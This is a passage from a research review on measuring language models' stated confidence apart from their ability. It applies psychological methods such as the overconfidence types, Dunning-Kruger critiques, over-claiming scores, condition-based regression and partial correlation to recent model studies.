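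This is good evidence that the scale measures response style, but weaker evidence that it fails to measure ability. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, so scores could not correlate with accuracy on those questions. The models differed only on the three summaries, where some high scorers did worse than low scorers. Jackson and colleagues also warn of a construct mismatch. The statements are written for a person who tries, copes and intends, and a developer may have trained its model to reject such descriptions. A low score would then reflect that training rather than doubt about solving problems.

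Response style also varied within some models. Qwen3-30B went from the minimum of 10 with no task to 30 after the maths problems, and the smaller Qwen3-4B ranged from 17 to 31. When Jackson and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" and similar questions, Gemma 3 27B lowered one total from 21 to 10. This may have been deference to the questioner rather than a second assessment.

### How far wording moves the number

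Comparing prompts is difficult because a new prompt often changes the answer as well as the confidence. Kim and Kang avoided this problem by supplying the answer and having five open-weight models write only the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the dataset's standard form of the answer 11.4 points more confidence than an alternative form, although both were correct. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of pairs and gave both answers equal confidence in 46%.

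The models gave an average confidence of just 18% to answers that were correct for a different question, so their confidence depended at least partly on the answer itself. They also seemed to favour familiar forms. The standard form of an answer matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative form. When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's, without being told which was its own. A preference for the answer the model would have given anyway also fits the view that confidence reflects commitment, so not every effect of wording is evidence that confidence merely reflects style.

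The range of the scale also affects how informative stated confidence is. Dai and Wang tried scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and found that 0–20 worked best on average. For every model, given its accuracy, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on that scale than on the usual 0–100. When the bottom of the scale was raised from 0 to 60, reports still mostly bunched near 100. Models kept to round numbers even on unusual scales such as 0–73, as they would if they were producing common numbers rather than rating their confidence on the scale.

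Some prompts rarely produce a usable confidence number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small models with five versions of each prompt. Under one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies to a task on the tone of film reviews. Under three others, the share ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the task. Averaging over the prompts would hide this variation and leave out the replies that failed.

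Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that overconfidence depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models got 16% to 29% of answers right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probabilities. Models that habitually state about 90% confidence would produce this pattern, since 90% is reasonable on an easy test but far too high on a hard one.

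### What training changes

The evidence so far is mostly correlational, so it can't show whether one underlying tendency produces both confidence and behaviour. Training experiments can test this more directly, because researchers change the model and then measure both.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote each set of reactions from the standpoint of someone with a single belief about themselves. The researchers trained one version of each model on the reactions of a person who feels incapable and another on those of a person who feels capable. They did the same for worthless and worthy, and for unlovable and lovable.

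Wu and colleagues then measured behaviour in three models on tasks unlike anything in the training data. They compared the probabilities the models gave to prewritten replies, rather than letting the models write their own. The table gives the difference between the negative and positive belief in each pair. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the Llama figures average three training runs.

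| Model | Belief pair | Stated confidence (1–9) | Answering "I don't know" | Stopping after being told it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | incapable / capable | −2.3 | +7.5 | +13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | worthless / worthy | −2.4 | +2.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | unlovable / lovable | −1.3 | +2.7 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | incapable / capable | −1.5 | +15.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | worthless / worthy | −1.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
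| Qwen3-8B | unlovable / lovable | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | incapable / capable | −0.7 | +11.9 | +11.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | worthless / worthy | −1.4 | +7.4 | +11.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | unlovable / lovable | −0.9 | +6.2 | +9.8 |

Lost knowledge cannot explain why the incapable version chose "I don't know" more often than the capable version. Without that option, their scores never differed by more than 2.2 points. On questions that both got right without the option, the incapable version was still 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when it was offered. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions used to train the incapable version.

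Something other than ability can therefore both lower stated confidence and raise abstention. If developers' training makes their models' characters differ in a similar way, a model's average confidence could predict how often it abstains, even among equally able models. Describing the belief in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also raised the rate of "I don't know" in three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tested.

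But stated confidence was a poor measure of the shared cause. In Qwen3-8B, feeling incapable and feeling worthless lowered confidence by nearly the same amount, yet "I don't know" answers rose by 15.8 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. In Gemma, the pair with the smallest drop in confidence had the largest rise in abstention. If lower confidence caused the models to abstain, the two changes should have matched more closely. The content of the belief also mattered, and a single confidence score does not capture it.

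Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73. A small added component read these predictions from the models' internal activity, so part of the gain may come from no longer relying on words.

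They then asked what the trained models had learned to detect. For each question they compared the prediction with accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and with consistency, which is

1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four, and 1% on each of the others, has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

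On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from its training data, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on science and medical questions. Where a model reliably picked the same wrong option, its predicted accuracy was far too high.

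These results count against the strongest form of the response-style view, since a model can learn to report something specific to each question, even on unfamiliar topics. They also suggest that stated confidence and behaviour share a cause that varies by question. A model whose probability is concentrated on one answer might state high confidence in it and also keep it when challenged, whether or not it is right. Stated confidence would then predict how firmly a model keeps its answers, beyond what its ability predicts. Yax and colleagues could not test this, because the training left the models unable to answer questions, and the study measured no other behaviour. We also do not know whether confidence stated without this training works the same way, given how weakly it followed accuracy.

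### Where simple questions work well

Some models can state informative confidence in words without being trained to do so. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, the trivia set on which Cacioli's seven models had failed. They asked for an answer and a confidence in one reply, and dropped one question because its answer was disputed. AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. A habit of stating "yes" more confidently than "no" can't explain these values, because the answers are names, places and other facts, not "yes" or "no".

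The exact figures are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight. One more mistake at DeepSeek's highest confidence would have lowered its AUROC to 0.91 or less. Checking the grading also mattered, because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as wrong, for instance because a model wrote "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell".

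Stated confidence also did better than agreement among repeated answers, which had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times, and six of the 17 mistakes recurred unchanged every time. Stated confidence must have contained some information about errors that repetition missed. This is a problem both for the view that confidence is only a habit and for the view that it measures only consistency.

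Wording still affected stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A system that sent answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would therefore treat some answers differently because the confidence question was paraphrased.

Results for a single model can differ just as much between tasks. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, yet its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 over tests of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. In Cacioli's screen, the same model's decisions to keep an answer were unrelated to correctness, and in Lee's age-matching task its confidence was slightly negatively related to correctness. Researchers who find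 no link between confidence and some behaviour therefore need to check that confidence varied and predicted correctness with their models, questions and prompt.

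## How psychologists separate self-assessment from ability

People who are good at a task tend to be confident about it, so a link between confidence and later success may come from skill alone. Psychologists faced this problem in people long before anyone studied it in language models. Their disputes produced several methods that also work for models, and exposed some statistical mistakes that are just as easy to make when studying models.

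### Self-efficacy and past performance

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea in *Self-Efficacy* (1977), drawing on experiments with people who were afraid of snakes. Participants read a graded list of tasks involving a snake, marked the ones they expected to manage, and rated their certainty on a 100-point scale. Bandura argued that these beliefs help cause behaviour because they affect what people attempt, how hard they try and how long they keep going.

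*Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance* (Stajkovic and Luthans, 1998) combined 114 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-efficacy and performance. When a second meta-analysis (Judge, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) controlled for intelligence, personality and experience, self-efficacy still predicted performance on simple tasks, but not on moderately or highly complex ones.

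Controlling for past performance is more contentious. Suppose confidence led a student to practise more last year, and the practice raised her marks. Controlling for last year's marks would then also remove part of the effect of her confidence. Bandura and Locke (2003) made this objection in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited*, in reply to Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), who had followed students through repeated rounds of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Students with higher self-efficacy played better than other students, but a given student tended to play worse after rounds in which self-efficacy had risen, perhaps because feeling sure made them less careful. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) later pooled studies that had measured the same people several times. Past performance predicted later self-efficacy much better than self-efficacy predicted later performance, and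 self-efficacy barely predicted later performance once they controlled for each person's general trend.

An experiment avoids the question of what to control for. In *Anchoring, Efficacy, and Action*, Cervone and Peake (1986) had people consider an apparently random high or low number before judging how many problems they could solve. Those who saw the high number judged themselves more capable and then persisted longer. The number could not have changed their ability, so this is better evidence that self-assessment can affect behaviour than any correlation would be.

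Bandura's objection to controlling for past performance is weaker for a model with fixed weights, which can't practise between questions. It could still apply within a single reply. A model that starts out unsure may reason for longer and so be more likely to answer correctly, in which case its accuracy depends partly on its initial confidence.

Bandura also wanted ratings tied to specific tasks, unlike the general self-efficacy scale that Jackson and colleagues gave to models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came closer to this by having models rate the effort each task took, their ability and their understanding, as well as their confidence, after completing it. The best single rating usually predicted failure better than confidence did, raising AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort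 and ability were the best predictors often enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Confidence as a trait

Lazar Stankov and colleagues studied a measure very close to a model's stated confidence. After each test question, they asked people how sure they were of their answer, as a percentage, and averaged the ratings over the test. *Self-Confidence and Performance on Tests of Cognitive Abilities* (Stankov and Crawford, 1997) found that people who were more confident on one kind of test tended to be more confident on others, and *Self-Confidence and Metacognitive Processes* (Kleitman and Stankov, 2007) found the same. Confidence ratings from different tests formed a factor that was related to accuracy but distinct from it.

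Stankov, Lee and colleagues (2012) compared confidence with other self-beliefs among secondary-school students in Singapore. Confidence predicted achievement in mathematics and English better than self-efficacy, self-concept or anxiety did. However, the confidence ratings may merely reflect ability, because people who rate an answer they have just given have fresh evidence about how they did.

The response-style view also predicts a stable trait, and stability alone can't show whether the habit affects anything else a person or model does.

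### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three. Overplacement is thinking you ranked higher relative to other people than you did. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate, whether or not the belief is flattering. A student who is certain she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score and been overprecise about it.

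Most research on models asks for confidence in one answer at a time, which can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur also overestimates their chance of having got that question right. Moore and Healy therefore asked about whole quizzes. They had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes and assign a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table gives the averages after people took each quiz but before they saw the answers.

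| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Overplacement, which is overrating oneself relative to others, showed the opposite pattern, as people thought they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better than others on easy ones.

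Moore and Healy explain both results with one idea. A quiz taker starts with an expected score m and, after the quiz, has a rough sense y of how it went. A sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y.

The weight w is the error variance in y divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the quiz taker's prior expectation. The vaguer the impression, the closer the estimate stays to m. If m is 5 and w is 0.2, someone who scored 1 will on average estimate 1.8, and someone who scored 9 will on average estimate 8.2. People know even less about others, so w is larger when they estimate someone else's score. If w is 0.5, the person who scored 1 would guess 3 for another participant and conclude that others had done better.

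This account doesn't assume that people are vain or want to look good, and the errors persisted through 18 quizzes of practice. The account doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. People assigned about 90% probability to ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time.

In the study, overestimation and overplacement also had an average correlation of +0.29 among people taking the same quiz, since both rise when someone has too high an opinion of their own score. Across the 18 quizzes, however, the correlation was −0.64. A researcher who treated them as two measures of one trait would get opposite answers from comparing people and comparing quizzes.

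### Why confidence minus ability misleads

The obvious measure of overconfidence is confidence minus ability, C − A. It describes a single person or model well. But when a researcher correlates it with another variable, the result can reflect that variable's relationship with ability, because ability is subtracted in the measure.

Suppose C and A are unrelated and have the same variance. The variance of C − A is then twice that of A, and

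r(C − A, A) = −1 / √2 = −0.71.

People with low ability will look overconfident even if ability has no influence on confidence at all. Now take a behaviour B that correlates 0.6 with ability and 0 with confidence. Its correlation with the difference is

r(B, C − A) = (0 − 0.6) / √2 = −0.42.

A researcher would conclude that overconfident people show less of the behaviour, although confidence has nothing to do with it.

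The problem can be worse for language models, because their average confidence often varies less than their accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across models, confidence has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated, then C − A correlates −0.95 with accuracy. "Overconfidence" then measures little more than how often a model gets questions wrong, and its correlation with the behaviour in the example becomes −0.57.

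*Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, a 2018 reply to critics by Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, uses four invented people to show that the mistake can also be made in reverse. Psychologists use "self-enhancement" to mean having a higher opinion of oneself than the facts support.

| Person | Ability | Self-view | Happiness | Difference (self-view minus ability) |
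|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Ray | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

In this example, happiness is exactly twice the self-view and doesn't depend on ability. Sam and Tom have the same self-view and are equally happy, though Sam overrates himself by 5 points and Tom by 1. Happiness still has a correlation of 0.38 with the difference between self-view and ability, which could be misread as evidence that overrating themselves makes people happier.

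### Residuals and condition-based regression

Residual scores remove the built-in link with ability. The researcher predicts each person's confidence from their measured ability, then subtracts that prediction from their actual confidence. Someone with a positive residual is more confident than is typical for their ability. By construction, the residual has no linear correlation with measured ability, but it can still correlate with real ability if the measure contains random error.

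In the four-person example, the residual self-view has a correlation of 0.76 with happiness. This shows that self-view matters among people of equal ability, but it would be wrong to conclude that overestimating their ability makes people happy.

Condition-based regression tests that stronger claim. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed it after finding that earlier methods confused the effects of a positive self-view with those of an inflated one. It starts from an ordinary regression,

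B = β₀ + β₁C + β₂A + error.

Suppose B is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. To conclude that B rises with overconfidence, a researcher must find that β₁, the coefficient on confidence, is positive and that β₂, the coefficient on ability, is negative. This means that B is higher for the more confident of two equally able models, and for the less able of two equally confident models. If only the first condition holds, B depends on confidence but not on the gap between confidence and ability.

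The next table compares the methods on four invented cases. Confidence and ability are unrelated and all variables have a variance of 1.

| What the behaviour depends on | β₁ | β₂ | Correlation with C − A | Correlation with residual confidence | Both conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 0 | 0.6 | −0.42 | 0 | no |
| Confidence only | 0.6 | 0 | +0.42 | 0.6 | no |
| Both, in the same direction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | no |
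| The gap between them | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.57 | 0.4 | yes |

The difference score wrongly indicates an effect of confidence when only ability affects behaviour, and it misses the effect of confidence completely when confidence and ability affect behaviour in the same direction. The residual, or equivalently β₁, is the right measure of whether stated confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability. Both conditions are necessary only for a claim about *over*confidence, which papers on language models often make based on a difference score.

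Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf (2017) criticised the method in *Self-Enhancement*, arguing that β₁ − β₂ depends on β₁ much as C − A depends on C, and so has the same problem. Humberg and colleagues replied that β₁ − β₂ tests only one of the two conditions they require. If β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 3, for example, the difference is positive but their test still shows no effect of overconfidence. Part of the disagreement was about terminology, since Krueger and colleagues thought most researchers used "self-enhancement effect" to mean β₁.

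Fiedler (2021) raised a different worry, about suppressor effects. A suppressor is a variable that improves a prediction mainly by removing irrelevant variation from another variable, so its coefficient can be sizeable even when its own correlation with the outcome is near zero. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues replied in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis* (2022) that the conditions describe what happens when one variable changes and the other stays fixed, whether or not there is a suppressor. They seem right about the algebra. Neither reply shows that confidence *causes* the behaviour, which a regression can't show without further assumptions.

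In three studies with 566 people in total, Humberg and colleagues found that many apparent effects of overrating one's intelligence came from a positive self-view alone.

### The Dunning-Kruger debate

The best-known finding about self-assessment shows how hard it is to measure separately from ability. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate their percentile, the share of people they had outscored. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter guessed somewhat too low.

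Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to answer well and to recognise a good answer, so poor performers lack the skills to notice their mistakes. An experiment supported this. After a short training in logic, the weakest students got better at telling which of their earlier answers were right, and lowered their estimates of how well they had done.

Krueger and Mueller (2002) offered a duller explanation in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*. It has two parts. Most people think they are better than average, and estimates that are only loosely related to scores fall closer to the average estimate than the scores fall to the average score. The latter is regression to the mean. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, estimates their percentile on average as

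65 + 0.15 × (true percentile − 50).

| Quarter | True percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 59 | +47 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63 | +26 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67 | +4 |
| Top | 87.5 | 71 | −17 |

This rule reproduces the famous pattern fairly well, although it applies equally to everyone and assumes that nobody has special trouble judging themselves. Krueger and Mueller replicated the original result, then found that the errors of low and high scorers became symmetrical when they removed either the better-than-average effect or the regression effect. They also found no sign that metacognitive skill, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, explained the link between low scores and large errors.

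In their reply, *Unskilled and Unaware—But Why?* (2002), Kruger and Dunning objected that Krueger and Mueller had used unreliable tests and poor measures of metacognitive skill. They also pointed out that regression can't explain why training changed people's estimates. This is their best argument because it rests on an intervention rather than a plot of errors against scores. In *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues corrected for test unreliability, which made the effect smaller but didn't remove it. They also offered people money for accurate estimates, but this didn't improve accuracy.

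Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* that on hard tasks the best performers could misjudge their standing more than the worst. People at every skill level estimate their standing lower when a task is hard, which makes low performers' estimates more accurate and high performers' less so.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested two predictions that don't follow from the regression account. If low ability impairs self-assessment, estimates should be more scattered among people of low ability, and self-assessment should follow ability less closely at the low end. The researchers checked the first prediction with the Glejser test, which fits a line predicting self-assessed from measured ability and then tests whether the size of the errors changes along it. They checked the second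 by adding a squared term to see if the line bends. Among 929 adults who rated their own intelligence and took a Raven's matrices test, the scatter did not change significantly and the relationship was almost perfectly straight.

Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) repeated both tests in another sample and did find an effect, but it was so small that they questioned whether it mattered. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran large studies of grammar and logic and modelled how people estimate their score from their sense of whether they got each question right. In the model that best explained their data, people's prior beliefs about their own ability pull their estimates towards the middle, and low performers are also worse at telling whether an answer was right.

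Regression and the better-than-average effect probably produce most of the original pattern, and a real difference in insight probably explains the rest, at least for skills such as grammar. A plot of models' overconfidence against their accuracy will slope downward for the same reasons. To show that weaker models have less insight, a researcher would need to compare a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, across models.

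### Over-claiming

*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a single test that measures both self-assessment and ability, which avoids subtracting one measure from another. People rated how familiar they were with 150 names, events, books and other items, from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Thirty of the items did not exist, so claiming to know them could not reflect knowledge.

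The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to describe how well an observer separates signals from noise. Let H be the share of real items a person claims and F the share of invented ones, and let z convert a proportion to a position on the normal curve. Then

knowledge = z(H) − z(F), and bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

In the first study, people claimed at least some familiarity with an average of 44% of real items and 25% of invented ones. The table compares a person with those rates to a hypothetical person who claims familiarity with more items of both kinds.

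| Person | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Knowledge | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| Freer claimer | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The invented items show that the two people know about the same amount but differ in how readily they claim to know things. If we counted only the real items, the second person would appear to know much more.

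Paulhus and colleagues gave the test to 137 students. The knowledge score predicted IQ (a standardised coefficient of 0.52), while the bias score predicted narcissism (0.35) and was related to how much people overrated their intelligence (0.25). Warning another group that some items were invented reduced their claims, but narcissistic people still claimed more than others. The test separated bias from ability well but not completely, since the bias score also had a small, statistically significant relationship with IQ (0.17).

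*Vocabulary overclaiming* identifies two remaining weaknesses. The results depend on which invented items are used, since some sound more familiar than others, and people may also exaggerate their knowledge of real items. The study therefore added an objective vocabulary test.

The technique would suit language models well, because a researcher can invent any number of people, papers and places. These would have to be new, since the published lists of fakes may be in a model's training data. How often a model claims to recognise things that don't exist could then measure its response style separately from its knowledge and stated confidence. Researchers could compare this measure with guessing rates like those on AA-Omniscience.

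### The hard-easy effect in language models

The human findings apply best to language models when researchers can control question difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, controlled it in a preregistered study of eleven models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Across all six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and in detecting false answers, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

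Those sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the team built LifeEval. It gives a model a person's sex and an age they have reached, then asks it to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. The models stated 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

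LifeEval rules out one explanation that complicated the Dunning-Kruger studies. Those studies grouped people by test scores that depended partly on luck, so some people in the bottom group had just been unlucky. LifeEval takes its true probabilities from life tables, which involve no such luck, so the hard-easy effect that remains must come from confidence itself. Confidence moved by 46 points while the true probability moved by 82. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, people's estimates moved by 7.1 points out of ten while their scores moved by 8.2, so people followed difficulty more closely, though on a very different task.

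The averages hide large differences between models. The last column of the table below gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. It is 0 if confidence falls as much as accuracy when difficulty rises, and about 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Model | Score on LifeEval | Mean confidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
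| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

No guess could have scored above 56.8% on average, and all four came close. Haiku and Sonnet had almost equal ability on this task, but Haiku's average confidence was 27 points higher. The models the researchers classed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the rest. They date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better still. Michael and colleagues had preregistered a plan to score each guess as right or wrong, but they disclose that they switched to the life-table probability, which makes the measure more precise.

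*Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 experiment using real questions from a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest problems, but that their difficulty ratings on the rest barely tracked their own success. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, copied Moore and Healy's design more directly. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B sets of ten science questions, from high-school to expert level, and asked how many they would get right. The models' estimates changed less with difficulty than people's do, and were more accurate when the models didn't also have to answer the questions. When GPT-4o answered 100 short factual questions and stated its confidence with each answer, its confidence averaged 87% and it got 31% right. When it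 only estimated its score, it predicted 25%, and it got 36% right in a separate run.

Xu and colleagues were less successful at measuring overplacement. They asked models to play an expert, a layman or a random person, and compared confidence in each role with the model's ordinary confidence. Models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, while their accuracy hardly changed. But this differs from Moore and Healy's comparison, because a model playing a layman is not estimating how a layman would do. The formula also subtracts the model's own error from the other's, whereas Moore and Healy do the reverse, so what Xu and colleagues call overplacement towards experts would count as underplacement in the original sense. Role-playing is more useful as a way to change stated confidence without changing ability, like the random numbers that Cervone and Peake showed people.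 However, a role can also change behaviour directly, regardless of its effect on confidence.

### Repeated questions and related models

People remember questions they have already seen, so psychologists usually get only one answer to each question from each person and must estimate ability from many different questions. Researchers can give a model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations that don't affect each other. The share of correct answers then estimates the model's chance of getting that question right, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which largely removes the effect of luck on a single question. Repetition can also show how much a confidence rating varies when the question stays the same.

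Comparisons between models have much less statistical power than comparisons between people. Gignac and Zajenkowski had 929 participants, enough to detect a correlation of less than 0.07. With the eleven models in the LifeEval study, a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That threshold assumes the models are independent, but they came from five developers, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If each developer counted as a single case, the threshold would be 0.88.

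Models from different developers also resemble one another, since they learn from much of the same text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that what models say about themselves is largely generic. In its preregistered test, the answers of a committee of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, by 0.11 on the paper's scale. A person's self-report is useful partly because it includes things other people don't know, and psychologists assume there is something individual to measure.

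## How to control for ability in language models

Controlling for ability starts with deciding whether to hold constant a model's general ability, its accuracy on one kind of task, or its chance of getting a particular question right. Two models with the same general capability score may know very different amounts about medicine, and a model that gets 70% of medical questions right may always answer one of them correctly and almost never another.

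The right control for ability depends on the claim being tested. To show that confident models hold firm when users disagree, a researcher should compare models that are equally accurate on the disputed questions. General ability may matter too, since a stronger model may be better at spotting a bad objection. To show that a single model holds firm on the questions it is confident about, the researcher should compare questions it is equally likely to get right. The model's capability score can't be used as the control here because it is the same for every question.

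### When controlling for ability is a mistake

Controlling for ability removes a misleading correlation when ability is a confounder. But ability can also be a mediator, meaning that confidence affects behaviour through it, and controlling for it can remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Bandura objected to controlling for past performance for this reason. The same problem could happen in a language model if being unsure leads to longer reasoning, which in turn changes accuracy. Measuring accuracy in separate runs with a fixed amount of reasoning avoids most of this problem.

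The worst variable to control for is a common effect, one that both confidence and behaviour influence. For example, some leaderboards rank chatbots by users' votes, and users may like a chatbot because it sounds confident or because it gives in to them. Among equally popular chatbots, the less confident ones will then tend to give in more. A researcher who controlled for popularity as a measure of ability would therefore find that confident chatbots give in less, even if confidence and giving in were unrelated.

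### Partial correlation

The partial correlation between confidence C and behaviour B, controlling for ability A, is

r(C, B | A) = [r(C, B) − r(C, A) × r(A, B)] / √[(1 − r(C, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)].

The product in the numerator is the correlation between confidence and behaviour that ability alone would produce. The denominator rescales what remains, because removing ability leaves less variation in both. We get the same number by predicting confidence from ability, predicting behaviour from ability, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors.

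Suppose confidence and behaviour have a correlation of 0.50 across models, confidence and ability 0.70, and behaviour and ability 0.65. Ability alone would produce 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, which leaves 0.045. The denominator is √(0.51 × 0.5775) = 0.543, so the partial correlation is 0.08. Nearly all of a respectable-looking correlation has gone. (Subtracting ability from confidence would not do this job, for the reasons psychologists discovered with difference scores.)

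The formula gives the same result whether ability is a confounder or a mediator. If confidence and ability correlate at 0.7, ability and behaviour at 0.7, and confidence and behaviour at 0.49, the partial correlation is 0 in both cases. Controlling for ability removes a spurious correlation if ability is a confounder, but a real effect if it is a mediator. In the popularity example, suppose confidence and giving in are unrelated but each has a correlation of 0.5 with popularity. The formula gives (0 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.33, so controlling for popularity creates a negative correlation between them.

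### What a noisy ability measure leaves behind

Even when a researcher chooses the right kind of ability, the formula works only if they measure that ability well. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 summer days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, a researcher using these ratings would have wrongly concluded that ice cream sales predict swimming pool deaths beyond temperature.

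The same thing can happen with confidence. Suppose ability correlates at 0.8 with both confidence and behaviour and fully explains the link between them. Confidence and behaviour then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their partial correlation controlling for true ability is 0. Random error multiplies a measure's correlations by the square root of its reliability, so an ability score with reliability 0.7 correlates at only 0.8 × √0.7 = 0.67 with each. Controlling for that score gives a partial correlation of (0.64 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) = 0.35.

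| Reliability of the ability score | Partial correlation left (true value 0) | p-value with 40 models | p-value with 400 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.36 | below 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | below 0.01 | below 0.001 |

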